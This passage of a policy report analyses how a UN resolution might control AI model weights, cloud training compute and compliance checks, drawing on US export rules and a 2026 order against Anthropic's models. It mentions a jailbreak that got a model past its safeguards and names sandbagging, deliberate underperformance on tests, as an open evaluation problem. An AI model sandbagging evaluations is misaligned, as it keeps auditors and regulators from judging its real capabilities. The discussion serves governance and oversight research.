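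The rule dealt with fine-tuning in two ways, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). Under a note on foreign-made weights, a controlled model remained controlled after fine-tuning or compression. Approved data-centre operators could fine-tune a controlled model without special permission if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in its original training. For a model at the threshold, that allowed $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about four times as many as were used to train the 70-billion-weight model. The limit could stop an operator from passing off a major new training run as fine-tuning, but it would not have affected the kind of retraining in Kim's example.

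The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies produced in data centres using controlled American chips. The United States could therefore claim authority over a model trained abroad by people who had never dealt with an American AI company. Some governments might prefer a Council rule because they would at least administer it themselves.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was still in the regulations a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, although later accounts often treat the announcement as the repeal. Commerce had formally repealed it by 2 December 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The rule is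 the most carefully drafted control on model weights so far, and a resolution could borrow its wording, but because companies never had to comply, it provides no evidence about whether licensing weights works.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Department of Commerce ordering it to suspend access to its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

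The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. The government had not published its evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether the danger justified the order.

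Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a named company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. It had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it applied to foreigners everywhere and to models that no export control had previously covered.

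It is doubtful that the law allowed the Commerce Department's order on foreigners' access to Fable. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable never sees its weights or source code, and that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The department had also cited a provision on military intelligence in a limited set of countries to justify an order covering all foreigners. By contrast, the January 2025 rule stated that approved data centres could keep offering access to hosted models.

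A customer sued on 23 June. Three days later, in a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Commerce allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, but Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

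The order showed that a hosted model does have a chokepoint. A government with authority over the company can stop the model's use worldwide in one evening, which no customs service could do with pumps. But the control was crude. To keep out a few possible attackers, Anthropic had to cut off all its customers, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. It also locked out foreign employees who might have helped to fix the problem.

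Only the United States could have done this. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own AI. A Council duty to control hosted models would formally fall on every state, but a few governments would carry it out and the rest would depend on their decisions. Governments can sometimes restrict a model without a formal order. Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at Washington's request. In August the administration reportedly completed an unpublished "voluntary framework" for such models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

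### Open weights and published material

The 2025 rule did not control open-weight models, whose developers put the weights online for anyone to download. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, even if their training had exceeded $10^{26}$ operations. This makes sense because refusing to sell a model achieves nothing if the buyer can download a better one for free. But it also means that a single company, in any country, could exempt every weaker closed model by releasing a strong open one.

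The exemption also gives developers an odd incentive to publish, because they would need a licence to send their weights to one university abroad but not to post them for the whole world. Under the American text, the conditions for approved data centres did not prevent the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A similar exemption in a Council resolution would let anyone avoid the licence by publishing, although most companies would lose their business if they did.

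Laboratories that build biological design models often have no such business to protect, since scientists gain from sharing their work. This is a serious problem for the proposed resolution because its legal case is strongest for AI that could help with biological weapons. An exemption for publication could leave many of the most important models uncontrolled, but without one, scientists would need a government's permission before publishing.

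Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the American exemption for widely disseminated software. That seems doubtful, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable but none could download it, and the journal's own argument about release depends on that fact. A Council text should define publication as making the material itself available, so that a popular hosted service does not count.

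### Distillation

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models this way.

Licensing weights does not prevent distillation, because the original weights never leave the server. Limiting how fast data can leave does not prevent it either. The 2025 rule required extra protection for any connection through which someone could extract a model's weights within six months. For the 140-gigabyte file in the earlier example, that is about 9 kilobytes per second. But a million answers of 4 kilobytes each total only 4 gigabytes, less than 3 per cent of the file. A distiller could collect them in about five days at that speed, and they would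 look much like ordinary customer traffic.

A government could respond by treating access to the model as an export. Harvard Law Review expects the Commerce Department to cite distillation in defense of this position, which it rejects by analogy with ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from an executable program, yet American law does not treat giving a foreigner the executable as a deemed export. The analogy is legally sound but less reassuring in practice, because a distiller can make do with an imperfect imitation and does not have to reconstruct anything.

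Rozenshtein considers the narrower possibility that particular answers could be controlled technology if they contain information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. Instructions for a cyber weapon might qualify, while a recipe or a translation would not. Controlling such answers fits export law better than banning access, but it would not stop distillation, because a distiller can learn a great deal from millions of harmless answers. Providers are better placed to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, and a resolution could at most ask states to encourage them to do so.

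### Would a global duty end the patchwork?

The argument for requiring every state to license dangerous software is that a buyer refused by one country can go to another. China, for example, is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Many states had no controls on intangible transfers when they first reported under Resolution 1540, and even EU members, which share a regulation, apply it differently. With a global requirement, the buyer would have fewer places to go, and companies in strict countries would be less likely to lose sales to those in lax ones.

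This argument is stronger for pumps than for files such as model weights. If nine countries out of ten control pumps, a buyer must get every pump from the tenth, which is slow and expensive and leaves a trail. But a single copy of a model's weights from one lax country can supply everyone who wants them. National control lists would also still differ, as they do under Resolution 1540.

Controls in a handful of countries would cover nearly all developers of the most advanced closed models. Laws in the other 180 or so countries would add little, unless a developer stores its weights in a foreign data centre or licenses them to a foreign partner. The foreign country then needs laws against theft and unauthorised transfer, which it may not have. A universal duty would be most useful for this fairly narrow problem.

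The burden on research would be much broader. Under a wide rule, a professor might need a licence to supervise a foreign student or send code to a co-author. The Wassenaar members learned that such rules can obstruct the people who find and repair software flaws, and those people got an exemption only after years of lobbying by well-organised American companies. Researchers in smaller countries might not get an exemption.

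Free speech is a further obstacle, particularly for algorithms and source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Weights are less clearly speech, because people don't read them for the ideas they express, but a ban on publishing them would still face a challenge. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the sharing of information "regardless of frontiers" and allows restrictions for national security only when they are necessary and set out in law. Duties under the UN Charter may prevail over that treaty, but a national court would not necessarily put them above its country's constitution.

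Both sides also appeal to the fact that no one can undo a release. Supporters of control say that governments must therefore act before publication. Opponents reply that most of the useful material is already public and that controls now would mainly burden people who obey the law. Each argument holds for some models. Acting early makes sense for a new model that tests show to be exceptionally dangerous, but it is far too late to control image recognition of the kind in Kim's example.

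### A narrow clause

A workable clause would drop the word "algorithms" and replace "dual-use software" with something much more specific. It could require four things:

1. States would prohibit anyone from knowingly supplying software or weights to a non-state actor for making or using a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or a weapon that selects and attacks targets without an operator.
2. States would require a licence to transfer unpublished weights if the model was on a short list of those that had given substantial help with such weapons in tests. Fine-tuned and compressed versions would stay on the list unless tests showed that they no longer gave that help.
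3. Anyone holding listed weights would have to protect them against theft and report a loss to the government.
4. The licensing duty would not apply to published material, basic research, the disclosure of security flaws or the ordinary use of a hosted model.

The prohibition would be the main control. Because it depends on what the supplier knows, it could cover a free download link or a hosted service as well as a sale. It would also avoid many of the problems with the 2004 definition of a non-state actor, since a company that lawfully builds autonomous weapons normally does so for a government. However, prosecutors would have to prove the supplier's knowledge, which a careful intermediary could make difficult.

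The list might contain only a few models at first, or none. Testing models would cost more than counting the operations used to train them, and governments would argue over the results, but a compute threshold would require licences for harmless chatbots and miss small biological models. The surveying firm in Kim's example would still get its model without a licence. If the firm then built a weapon for an armed group, it would break the law, but the export office would have had no reason to stop the sale.

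The exemption for published material would remain the clause's weakest point. The Council could "call upon" states to have developers test biological models before releasing the weights. This would not bind states, so it would not create a worldwide system of permission to publish. A government that thought the danger serious enough could require the tests domestically, subject to its own constitution.

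## Controlling access to cloud computing for AI training

Governments may be unable to stop people from copying a model, but they can try to control who rents the computers to train one. Nicolini's clause on cloud training gives no threshold or procedure, though other researchers have worked on both since 2023. With their schemes, governments could identify almost every company that rents enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. But they would miss most of the small groups that a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would target, because those groups need very little computing power.

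### Why regulators look to the cloud

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can use the same chips over the internet if they are in a data centre in Malaysia. Because no chip enters China, restrictions on where chips can be shipped may not cover this use. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. Kim warns in *Artificial Intelligence* that someone developing AI for weapons could rent the latest chips without importing any.

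The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), it sells Chinese companies computing power from chips in South-East Asia, and American officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. Diverting chips would break long-standing export rules, but whether renting them out was legal was much less clear. BIS has since made claims about past rentals that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

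Cloud computing also lets a regulator deal with a small number of companies. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, name Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia as examples of the well-resourced firms that offer the most advanced computing. Providers charge for each hour a customer uses a chip, so their bills already show roughly how much computing each customer has used. They can also cut a customer off at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export.

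Egan and Heim based their scheme on banking law, which requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Microsoft and other researchers had already suggested something similar for AI, but Egan and Heim set out what a cloud provider would have to do.

### From identity check to cut-off

If a company wanted to rent 30,000 chips for three months, the provider would first check its identity. In Egan and Heim's version, the provider would collect the company's proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors, and the name, nationality and home address of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who ultimately owns or controls it. The provider would compare these details with government registers and sanctions lists. It would also ask about the general purpose of the computing and whether the company will sublet any of it.

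The full check applies only to customers who will cross a threshold, which Egan and Heim would set as a total number of operations. The provider can estimate this total from the number of chips, their speed and the hours billed. Since a customer may start small and add chips over time, the provider has to keep a running total and finish the check before the customer reaches the threshold.

Egan and Heim want providers to then report to the government any customers that fit a "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of their money can't be identified. Reporting every large customer would be simpler and harder to evade, but it would reveal many ordinary business plans to the government.

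The government then decides whether the customer needs a licence and whether to grant it. The provider can withhold the chips in the meantime. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests this for developers who have not shown that they notified the authorities. Deciding whom to refuse is the least developed part of the published schemes, which explain much better how to identify a customer. A Council resolution would need its own grounds for refusal, such as evidence that the customer was working on a biological weapon.

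If a customer breaks the conditions, the provider can reduce the customer's computing power, stop the job or close the account. Heim and colleagues consider closing accounts highly feasible because providers already do it. But developers save copies of the weights during training, so a customer who has downloaded the latest copy can continue elsewhere after being cut off.

### What a provider can see

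Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several. The table summarises what they found.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it shows | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting | Often |
| Number of chips and hours | Yes | The most computing the customer can have used | Hardly at all |
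| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the job resembles large-scale training | Yes, but the job will probably run more slowly |
| Activity of the chips inside each machine | Some providers do | The type of job and a closer count of its operations | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code and training data | Normally no | What the model is learning to do | The provider normally cannot look |

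A very large training run is fairly easy to recognise. Tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet. A popular chatbot may use as many chips to answer its customers, but it constantly sends and receives data over the internet.

Automatic recognition is less reliable for smaller jobs. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy, using only technical data from the machines. They doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, where customers' programs and hardware vary much more. Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high, because a provider that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary jobs would make 500 reports about innocent customers.

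The bottom row of the table matters most for a non-proliferation rule. A provider may be able to tell that a customer is training a model, but not whether the model will learn to recognise tumours or tanks. It also cannot normally check whether the training data are novels or virus genomes. The customer can state a purpose, but that statement is about as reliable as an end-use statement for exported software.

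Cloud providers may eventually be able to verify facts about a training job without seeing the customer's code or data. Some chips have a sealed area where a program can run hidden from the provider. In principle, the chip could certify a single fact about the job, such as whether it used a particular dataset, and keep everything else secret. Heim and colleagues say that nobody has fully validated these methods in commercial use. For now, the technology mostly helps customers keep their work private, including customers who want to conceal misuse.

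### Two training runs

The rule of thumb given earlier, $C \approx 6ND$, estimates training compute by multiplying a model's parameters (its weights) by its training tokens and by 6. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

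This can be converted into rented time by assuming that each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a common training chip. One chip-hour then provides $1.44 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

The first customer is training a model at the frontier, with 500 billion parameters and about 33 trillion tokens. By the formula, this takes $10^{26}$ operations:

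$$\frac{10^{26}}{1.44 \times 10^{18}} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

With 30,000 chips, the run takes 96 days. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies roughly half the useful speed per chip assumed here. On either estimate, the provider will know it has an exceptional customer. At an assumed price of \$3 per chip-hour, the bill for the 30,000-chip run is about \$208 million.

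The second customer is fine-tuning an existing model with 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens:

$$\frac{6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{9}}{1.44 \times 10^{18}} \approx 33 \text{ chip-hours}$$

A single server with eight chips finishes this training run in a little over four hours, for about \$100. The frontier run uses two million times as much computing.

A threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would therefore cover the frontier developer but miss the second customer. Lowering it enough to cover both would also bring in students, hospitals and most small software firms. Egan and Heim acknowledge that small specialised models can already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but would leave these models to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to cover them would mean collecting too much information to be useful.

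That choice doesn't suit a resolution about non-state actors, though it is sensible for a scheme about frontier AI. An armed group is unlikely to spend \$208 million training a model from scratch when it can download one and adapt it. Most of the companies above the threshold are already well known.

Biological models might justify a separate, lower threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one at $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. At the assumed speed, training a model of that size takes about 69,000 chip-hours, or about a month on 100 chips. This threshold is much better suited to biological threats, where the Council has its strongest legal case. But many other customers rent 100 chips for a month, and the provider cannot see which of them are using biological data. The lower threshold would therefore work mainly for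 laboratories that declared their data honestly.

### How a threshold ages

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better methods raise the efficiency of training about sixfold a year. Over two years that makes a factor of 36, so a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6^2} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{24}$$

A developer would need about 1.9 million chip-hours instead of 69 million, or about 830 chips instead of 30,000 running for 96 days. Under a fixed threshold, the provider would have no duty to report the run. The sixfold figure is an average, and the compute needed for some abilities will fall more slowly, but even a threefold gain each year would cut the requirement to a ninth in two years.

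The threshold of $10^{26}$ operations is already too high to catch many of the leading models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than this in training, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that outsiders' estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, so those estimates would be of little use to a government. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Having a lot of it remains a good sign that a company is doing serious work, but the amount used in a single training run has become a poor measure of what the model can do.

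Egan and Heim want government and industry to review the threshold regularly, and they give reasons to raise it, such as better defences against misuse, as well as reasons to lower it. Regular review would be awkward for the Council because any change to the threshold would be subject to the same vetoes or no-objection procedure as a change to a control list.

Lowering the threshold automatically would avoid the votes, but the threshold would soon cover far too many people. If it began at $10^{26}$ and fell sixfold each year, it would reach about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ after five years, and 100 of today's chips can do that much work in less than four days. It would be better for the resolution to state the purpose of the threshold and let each government set the number. However, governments would then choose different numbers, and customers could choose providers in whichever country's threshold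 suited them.

### American proposals and their status

The United States has come closest to adopting a customer identity scheme for cloud computing. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to make American providers report foreign customers who trained very large models, with the threshold initially set at $10^{26}$ operations. In January 2024 Commerce proposed rules that would have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and to report these large training runs.

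The broad identity check drew most of the criticism. Heim and colleagues cite objections that it would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. Their paper considers a narrower scheme, limited to frontier AI, in which providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell them and enforce the rules. They also note that the US government could make providers restrict foreign customers only in connection with malicious cyber activity. It had no explicit power to make them stop a foreigner from training a model that someone might misuse later, and a Council clause would probably require that power.

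The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A 2021 order that also supported the identity checks was not revoked, but Congress has since concentrated on China's access to chips.

The main US bill is the *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require licences for remote access to controlled items and impose penalties, as it can for exports. The bill defines remote access as "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent" use of a controlled item by a foreign person through a network connection. It would not itself ban any particular cloud rental, because BIS would still have to write the rules.

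Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that this version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and in mid-November ABC News reported only that it had passed the House. A weaker proposal from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

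Meanwhile, BIS began to regulate cloud access through its controls on chip exports. In January 2026 it made strict customer identity checks a condition for certain chip exports to China, so that buyers would not resell remote access to banned users (Federal Register, 2026). A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other listed countries. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days or face future export restrictions. BIS decides each application on its merits, and it exempted the recommendation systems that online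 shops and social media companies use.

The threshold in this rule applies to the computing power available at one time, not the total computation a training run uses. It is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, these chips would take more than ten years to complete the $10^{26}$ run, about eight months to train the 70-billion-weight model from the start of this report, and under three minutes to do the small fine-tuning job.

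The new rule applies well below the frontier, but it would still miss a customer who rented a single server. It was not meant to catch such customers, because it is aimed mainly at Chinese companies, whereas Resolution 1540 deals with people acting without any state's authority.

Most countries would find the US approach hard to copy. The United States can set conditions on data centres abroad because they depend on chips that its export law covers. A country that makes no such chips would have to regulate the rental service itself. The Remote Access Security Act would allow the United States to do this, but Congress has not yet enacted it. The Security Council would therefore be asking some 190 governments for a kind of control that the United States, its leading advocate, has only partly put in place.

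### Split workloads, shell companies and private machines

A customer can try to stay below a computing threshold by dividing AI training among several providers. When American banks had to report cash transactions above \$10,000, people similarly began making several smaller deposits, and Congress eventually made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the reports.

Splitting a training run between distant data centres working at the same time is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Training in stages is easier. The developer could train for 24 days with one provider, move the saved weights to a second, and continue until four providers had each supplied a quarter of the $10^{26}$ operations, so that none of them would see a run above the threshold.

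Heim and colleagues reply that providers should measure the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer using 30,000 chips is conspicuous after one day, whatever the total. But the rate threshold has to be low enough to catch such a customer. The 2023 order made companies report clusters with a theoretical speed of $10^{20}$ operations per second, and 30,000 H100s reach only about a third of that. Providers could also compare records, although Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may restrict what they can share. With a sensible rate threshold, the reply is convincing for large runs, but not for a job of 33 chip-hours, which is too small to need splitting to avoid detection.

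Shell companies are a more serious problem because they can defeat the identity check at any scale. A banned organisation can set up a new firm in another country, with a local director and a clean record. Regulators respond by checking who owns the firm. BIS applies its chip controls to companies whose ultimate parent is in a listed country, wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace the beneficial owners.

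This works better against a subsidiary of a large Chinese company than against an armed group, which has no corporate headquarters or parent company. The definition of a beneficial owner that Egan and Heim cite covers anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. Five associates with 20 per cent each would fall below the ownership threshold, and the provider might never learn which of them gave the orders. Financial investigators sometimes commission intelligence reports on such customers. A provider might do the same for a contract worth \$208 million, but not for one worth \$100.

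Some large technology companies own their data centres rather than renting computing capacity, and India, Britain and Japan are among the countries seeking more capacity of their own. Egan and Heim leave open whether the scheme should apply to in-house computing. Heim and colleagues want extra outside scrutiny where the provider and the developer are the same firm, since that firm would profit from a false report. A Council resolution would have an advantage over national rules, which can drive customers abroad, because it could oblige every government to supervise the data centres on its territory. Whether anyone could inspect those data centres internationally is a separate problem.

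Even if every cloud provider were supervised, someone with a small training job could run it on their own hardware. The graphics card in the earlier drone example sustains $10^{13}$ operations per second, so it could do the 33 chip-hour job in about eight weeks. To fit the model into the card's memory, the user would probably have to adjust only a small part of the weights, which is a common technique. A group that a cloud provider turned away could buy a few cards and finish sooner. Cutting off cloud access therefore only delays someone who needs one server. It is much more effective against someone who needs 30,000 chips, because there is almost nowhere else to get them.

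### Privacy and users in poorer countries

Cloud providers offer privacy as part of their service, and customers may fear that an identity scheme will expose their work. Heim and colleagues answer this concern fairly well for large customers. The provider already has their billing records and technical data, so it can estimate the size of a job without reading any code. It could also keep most records to itself and report a customer only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

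Foreign customers have more reason to worry, because their data may be subject to two governments. Heim and colleagues cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires Chinese companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and a 2022 case in which the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that when a customer is from an allied country, the provider could report to the customer's own government instead of to Washington. That may reassure a German company, but it would not protect a dissident from their own government.

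The scheme's intrusiveness depends mostly on the threshold. At $10^{26}$ operations, it would affect a few companies that can afford lawyers. A threshold low enough to cover a customer who spends \$100 would give governments a register of nearly everyone who trains an AI model, most of whom would be of no interest to weapons inspectors.

For users in poorer countries, the cost of the check may matter more than privacy. Renting is often their only way to use advanced chips, since few universities or hospitals there can afford to buy them. If a provider has to spend several hundred dollars verifying a customer who will pay \$100, it will probably refuse the customer, especially in a country with poor company registers. Banks have reacted to identity rules by closing accounts in places they consider risky. The risk factors that Egan and Heim suggest would add to the problem, because a provider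 could report a customer for coming from a country on an international list of money-laundering risks. In August 2023 that list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, so a clinic in Myanmar could be reported without having done anything wrong.

Egan and Heim's scheme spares small customers the full check because they fall below its threshold, as supporters can point out. It can do so only because it is not designed to catch small groups. If the Council gave clinics the same exemption, it could no longer claim to be stopping an armed group from renting a server.

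The November 2026 rule gives poorer countries another reason for suspicion. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An Indonesian firm that wants to build a data centre in Jakarta may therefore have to wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same city does not. Washington can defend the difference by arguing that it has more power over its own companies, but the Indonesian firm still loses business.

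A fairer Council clause would require only a quick check of small customers' names against the Council's own sanctions lists. It would require ownership checks and reports only for very large customers, or when the provider had specific evidence of work on a prohibited weapon. A refused customer should get reasons and a chance to appeal, unless this would endanger an investigation. The name check would catch a listed group that rented under its own name. To catch a group that used another name, the provider would need a tip from the police or an intelligence service, because a few hours on one server would not look unusual.

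## Checking compliance by states and companies

The clauses on transfers and cloud computing would require governments to pass and enforce laws that AI developers and cloud providers must obey. Under Resolution 1540, the Security Council has monitored governments' laws for more than twenty years without inspectors or penalties, and nearly every government has reported to it at least once. Checking companies would be a new task. The available methods work best on large data centres that their owners have declared, and least well on the armed groups that the resolution is meant to stop.

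### How the 1540 Committee checks governments

A government first sends the committee a national report on its laws. The committee's experts enter the laws in a matrix, a table with a row for each duty in the resolution and separate columns for legislation and enforcement. For example, if a country has made it a crime to broker nerve-agent ingredients, the experts record the statute and the penalty, but they leave the cell empty if they find nothing. The committee uses the matrix to see where a country needs help and does not treat an empty cell as proof of a violation.

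A government can ask for help filling the gaps, and the committee then looks for another state or international organisation to provide it. A government can also write a voluntary action plan or take part in a peer review, as Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan did together in 2017. But the experts have no mandate to approach a government uninvited, according to the Stimson Center, and the committee has no systematic way of assessing risks. A country with a large chemical industry and a small budget therefore gets no official advice on whether to spend its money on ports or laboratories.

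By August 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent a first report, according to the United Nations summary of that month's briefing, compared with 129 in 2006. Only 48 had put forward action plans, and the committee had 33 requests for assistance from 24 states. The committee's latest comprehensive review, from November 2022, found that states had generally strengthened their prohibitions on non-state actors. According to Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the review also found that some states still lacked the money, technical expertise, legal frameworks or capacity to carry out the resolution fully.

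These figures mostly measure paperwork. A first report may be twenty years old, and nobody from the committee visits ports to check whether customs officers inspect cargo. Some governments struggle even with the paperwork. The Stimson Center cites a survey that reached the official contacts of 105 states and received 34 replies. Many respondents had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their own role.

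The committee is also slow to give technical advice. In 2011 the Council asked it to consider preparing a technical reference guide, but its first voluntary guide to export controls came out about fifteen years later. The experts' proposals also go through the no-objection procedure, and in November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from regional meetings, according to Security Council Report. The Council did not appoint its 2025 committee chairs until 29 May. The delay was even longer the following year, and Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reported that members still could not agree on the posts.

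A similar committee for AI would probably collect reports from most countries within a decade or two, but it would have trouble judging them. Suppose its matrix had a row for laws on the transfer of model weights. For at least a year, the experts could have filled in the American cell with a detailed regulation that the Commerce Department had already announced it would not enforce. A careful expert would have noticed that public announcement, but a government that quietly left a rule unenforced would be much harder to catch.

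If eight countries without leading AI developers or very large data centres failed to report, it would do little harm. But an uninformative report from the United States or China would be a serious problem, and either country could block a follow-up under the present committee's procedures.

### Nicolini's five monitoring tools

Nicolini proposes monitoring AI itself through software audits, model cards, digital supply-chain tracking, oversight of access to cloud computing, and verification of autonomous functions. She doesn't say who would use these tools. The most natural arrangement would be for each government to appoint a regulator to collect the information from companies and send a summary to a UN committee.

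In a software audit, the developer gives an auditor access to the code, training records and model, and the auditor runs tests. The auditor of a biological design model, for instance, could measure how much it improves scientists' designs for a harmless protein. The auditor can also record a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file of weights. If anyone changes a single weight, the hash will almost certainly change, so a later inspector can tell whether the company is still running the model that passed the audit. A new hash doesn't show whether the change was dangerous, so the auditor has to test the model again.

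An audit is better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out, because a model that fails a test may pass it after fine-tuning or with better instructions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test, among the open problems of model evaluation. A developer could also give auditors a weaker model than the one it uses. MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, concludes in its *Summary* (2026) that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

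A model card is a developer's description of a model's training, intended uses, test results and known faults. It takes little work to write, so even a small laboratory could submit one. The regulator can compare it with an audit, and a false statement could be grounds for prosecution. But the card contains only what the developer knows and is willing to disclose. For the aerial-photograph model in Kim's example, an honest developer would write that the model finds cars, lorries and people. That description would be accurate when the model was sold, but less than two hours of retraining would make it out of date.

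For supply-chain tracking, a company would submit a list of the software libraries, existing models, datasets and chips behind its product. If thieves stole a dangerous model, the regulator could use the lists to find every declared product that contained it, but not undeclared copies. Chips are easier to track because each one can be in only one place. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers on-site inspections effective but expensive. Video tours are cheaper, though a dishonest owner could stage one or fake the footage with AI.

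A third method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server whose location is known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. If the answer arrives after $t$ milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is

$$d = \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t \text{ kilometres}$$

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be less than 500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster. This check also relies on a secret key that the chip uses to identify itself, and MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from a present-day chip. Another machine in Singapore could then use the key to answer in place of a chip that had left the country.

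Oversight of cloud access would rely on the providers' identity checks and usage records, which show who rented the computing power but not what a model learned. The regulator would also have to check whether providers had falsified their records, and most of the recent research can help with that.

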